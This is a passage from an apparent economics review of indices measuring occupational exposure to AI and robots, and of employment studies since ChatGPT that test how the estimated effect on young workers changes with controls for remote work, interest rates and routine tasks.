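R_a is the sum of ability a's 16 ratings, each between 0 and 1. The weight w_oa is the ability's importance in occupation o divided by 5, times its level divided by 7. Suppose that only two abilities matter, manual dexterity with an R of 8 and written comprehension with an R of 2. A packer with weights of 0.4 on dexterity and 0.1 on comprehension scores (0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.5 = 6.8. A proofreader with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 scores 3.2.

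Among the 774 occupations, pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators have the highest exposure, and university teachers and telemarketers are near the bottom. Exposure is higher in occupations with lower wages (rank correlation −0.42) and in those that require less education (−0.71). Truck and bus drivers are in the top 20 for exposure but at the bottom on RTI, so RTI is a poor guide to which jobs a newer robot could do. RTI can still control for office software.

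Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound because it ignores cost, safety rules and the limits of current machines. They advise using it only to rank occupations, because the language model's ratings matched human ratings more closely in order than in level.

### How far the scores overlap

Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues compared an AI exposure index with the older measures in *Towards the Terminator Economy* (2024). They asked three open language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how well AI could perform each of 19,281 O*NET tasks. They kept the most common rating, or the lowest if all three differed, and averaged the task ratings within each occupation. The question covered image processing and robots as well as language models, so the index covers more than generative AI.

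Their index correlated most strongly with Felten and colleagues' AI score. The correlations with Webb's AI patent score and with Acemoglu and Autor's offshorability index were much weaker, though all were statistically significant. The index correlated negatively with Frey and Osborne's older estimates of which jobs computers could take over. On Acemoglu and Autor's task scores, AI exposure was only weakly related to routine cognitive work and negatively related to routine manual work.

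The weak correlation between AI exposure and offshorability would make the two easier to separate, but it may be due mainly to how the offshorability index is built. Acemoglu and Autor's score records personal contact and physical work, but has no item for whether a worker can send the results electronically. Measures of remote work capture this, and they overlap with AI exposure far more. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, report a rank correlation of 0.77 between the share of an occupation's job adverts that offer home working and an AI index by Eloundou and co-authors, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could speed up substantially.

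*The Delegation Divide* (2026) scores occupations by how much of their work people could hand over to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The score correlates at 0.11 with Webb's patent score for AI, −0.26 with his score for software and −0.74 with his score for robots. Across 22 broad job families, Sartor and colleagues find a rank correlation of −0.93 between robotics exposure and Felten and colleagues' language-model score.

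Regional exposure to newer robots has a strong negative correlation with exposure to AI, so a study of newer robots that covers the years after 2022 needs a control for AI. Otherwise, any jobs that AI eliminates will make robots look less harmful than they are. But there may be too few regions that differ in one exposure and not the other to separate the two effects.

Routine cognitive and routine manual work also need separate controls. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) covers 681 occupations and regresses an AI score, on a scale from 0 to 2, on nine older measures. A one-standard-deviation increase in routine cognitive work was associated with a score 0.047 higher, and the same increase in routine manual work with a score 0.044 lower. Because these effects nearly offset each other, a control that adds the two measures together would miss most of their relationship with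 the AI score.

AI exposure also partly measures the use of ordinary software. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), which uses answers from 5,762 workers, the link between an occupation's AI exposure and reported AI use fell from 0.226 to 0.149 after controlling for the use of three other workplace technologies, so about a third of the link reflected a general tendency to work with technology.

This overlap with older trends can produce results that AI could not have caused. Colombo and colleagues found that occupations more exposed to AI had faster employment and wage growth throughout 2003–2023, and interpreted this as a productivity gain from AI. Language models did not exist in 2003, so the early part of the pattern must have another cause, most likely the long-running growth of professional work.

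### Employment studies since ChatGPT

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much an estimate of AI's effect can change when researchers add controls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using Eloundou and co-authors' index, and compared employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed group. Older workers had no comparable gap.

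Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared the share of hires that went to junior workers before and after 2023 across occupations with different exposure to AI and to home working.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025; since updated with data to June 2026) uses the US government's monthly labour force survey. The researchers scored each occupation's exposure at successive stages of AI capability, from before chatbots to the arrival of agents. They then related the increase in exposure to the change in employment over three years, controlling for the age, sex, race, education and region of each occupation's workers.

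| Study | Outcome | Control added | AI estimate without it | AI estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs at ages 22–25, most against least exposed group, percentage points | Exposure to interest rates | −17.9 | −17.8 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The same | Home working | −17.9 | −15.2 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The same | Share of graduates | −17.9 | −9.1 |
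| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | The same | All three | −17.9 | −8.0 |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of hires, percentage points per standard deviation | Home working | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Dominski and colleagues | Workers under 30, log points per standard deviation | Change in home working | −8.20 | −7.60 |
| Dominski and colleagues | The same | Initial home working and its change | −8.20 | −4.70 |
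| Dominski and colleagues | The same | Industry shares | −8.20 | −6.57 |

Of the controls in the payroll study, the graduate share changes the estimates most, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as the two ends of a range. Controlling for it removes part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, but removes a confounder if the pandemic damaged graduates' prospects in other ways. It is hard to distinguish these cases with the data because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates.

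The payroll records also show a larger fall than national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample and 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not distinguishable from zero.

### Remote work or AI

Lambert and Schindler's AI estimate shrank by about 70 per cent when they controlled for home working, while the estimate for home working shrank only from −1.69 to −1.42. They conclude that much of what other studies attribute to AI comes from remote work, which makes inexperienced staff harder to supervise and train. Firms and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021–22 also hired fewer juniors later, which supports their explanation.

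Lambert and Schindler also simulated whether measurement error could have led them to attribute AI's effect to home working, and found that this would require implausibly large errors in the AI index. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same specification with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share after controlling for home working. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use data from online professional profiles. The two studies also define juniors differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role.

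Dominski and colleagues' results fall between the two. Controlling for the change in home working barely affected their estimate, but controlling for its initial level as well cut the estimate by more than two-fifths and left it significant only at the 10 per cent level. They note that changes in home working during the study may themselves be a response to AI, which makes the initial level the safer control. On this evidence, remote work accounts for some of the fall in young workers' jobs, and the share that can be attributed to AI depends on the dataset.

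### The end of cheap credit

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and higher rates discourage hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate barely changed when they controlled for this, but the control is a weak test because it measures how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly through industries that produce goods, such as construction. It may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on software firms and other office-based employers.

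Timing gives better evidence. In Sweden, according to an article on ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, job adverts began to fall in April 2022, right after the central bank first raised interest rates, in occupations with high and low AI exposure alike. Interest rates are therefore a good explanation for the first drop in hiring, but they explain the later years less well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argue that rates do not account for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In their payroll data, the gap was still widening in 2026, after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

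The pandemic boom in exposed occupations complicates the timing evidence. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. They returned to their earlier position in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so a reversal of the boom could explain the fall up to that point but not the roughly 17 points lost afterwards.

### Offshoring and older routine trends

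The main controls in the three studies do not measure offshorability or RTI, so their evidence on both is indirect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI-exposed occupations lost young workers even among jobs that people cannot do from home, and took this as a sign that outsourcing and remote work were not the only causes. But the classification they used counts bookkeeping and file clerks among those jobs. Firms have been moving bookkeeping to software and foreign staff for years, so the test cannot rule out either as an explanation.

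Dominski and colleagues found that office and administrative occupations, which employ 13 per cent of young workers, account for 42 per cent of their estimate. Customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Older software and foreign call centres also threaten these workers' jobs.

Several of their checks nevertheless tell against a steady clerical decline as the whole explanation:

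- The same regression for the years from 2018 to 2022 gave −0.70 with a standard error of 2.06, whereas a long-running trend should have appeared in both periods.
- Leaving out office and administrative occupations reduced the estimate from −8.20 to −6.23, which was still significant.
- Comparing occupations only with others in the same broad group, such as clerks with other clerks, gave −9.72.

These checks are much weaker at ruling out offshoring as an explanation, because a new wave of it after the pandemic would not appear in the earlier period. A researcher could add Blinder and Krueger's offshorability ratings, which were assigned by coders, or track service imports and hiring abroad by the same firms.

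Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a result that credit and remote work do not obviously predict. They used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, and separated requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, each standard deviation increase in requests that hand over a task was associated with a 9.8 per cent fall in employment, while requests for help had no significant association. Tasks that people can hand over completely are probably also easier to codify, so this pattern does not separate the effect of AI from that of older software unless the regression includes a routine score.

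### AI exposure across regions

Regional studies face the same rival trends with fewer observations. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, found that employment and wages fell more in US commuting zones that adopted more AI, and that the losses were distributed similarly to those from routine-biased technological change. AI may be continuing the older process, or the zones that adopted more AI may have had more routine work to lose. Controlling for each zone's share of routine employment before AI spread would help to distinguish these explanations.

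Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, combined AI adoption by industry with local employment shares and found that job losses came more through services than manufacturing. Economic Policy's summary of the study, *AI adoption and jobs*, puts the resulting fall in the employment rate at 0.6 percentage points in the average zone over two decades. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the result concerns earlier kinds of AI. The period also overlaps with the years in which Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that routine work increasingly predicted job losses outside manufacturing. A regional AI study should therefore control for the routine share of service jobs as well as the routine share of all jobs.

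The table matches controls to technologies. In every row, the scores should describe jobs before the technology spread.

| Technology studied | Main controls | Use only as a check | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, 1990s to 2010s | Routine cognitive share, offshorability, import competition | Replaceability, Webb's robot score, routine manual share | The checks partly measure exposure to the robots themselves |
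| Generative AI | Routine cognitive and routine manual shares, entered separately; exposure to home working; coder ratings of offshorability | Share of graduates | Clerical decline and remote work are rival causes, while education may be a channel for AI |
| AI before ChatGPT | Routine share of service jobs, Webb's software score | Offshorability from O*NET | Office software affected many of the same service jobs, and the O*NET index is a weak proxy for actual offshoring |
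| Newer, more adaptable robots | AI exposure, Webb's robot score, routine cognitive share | On-site score from O*NET | AI affects the opposite jobs and older robots are a rival trend, while on-site work largely describes what newer robots could do |
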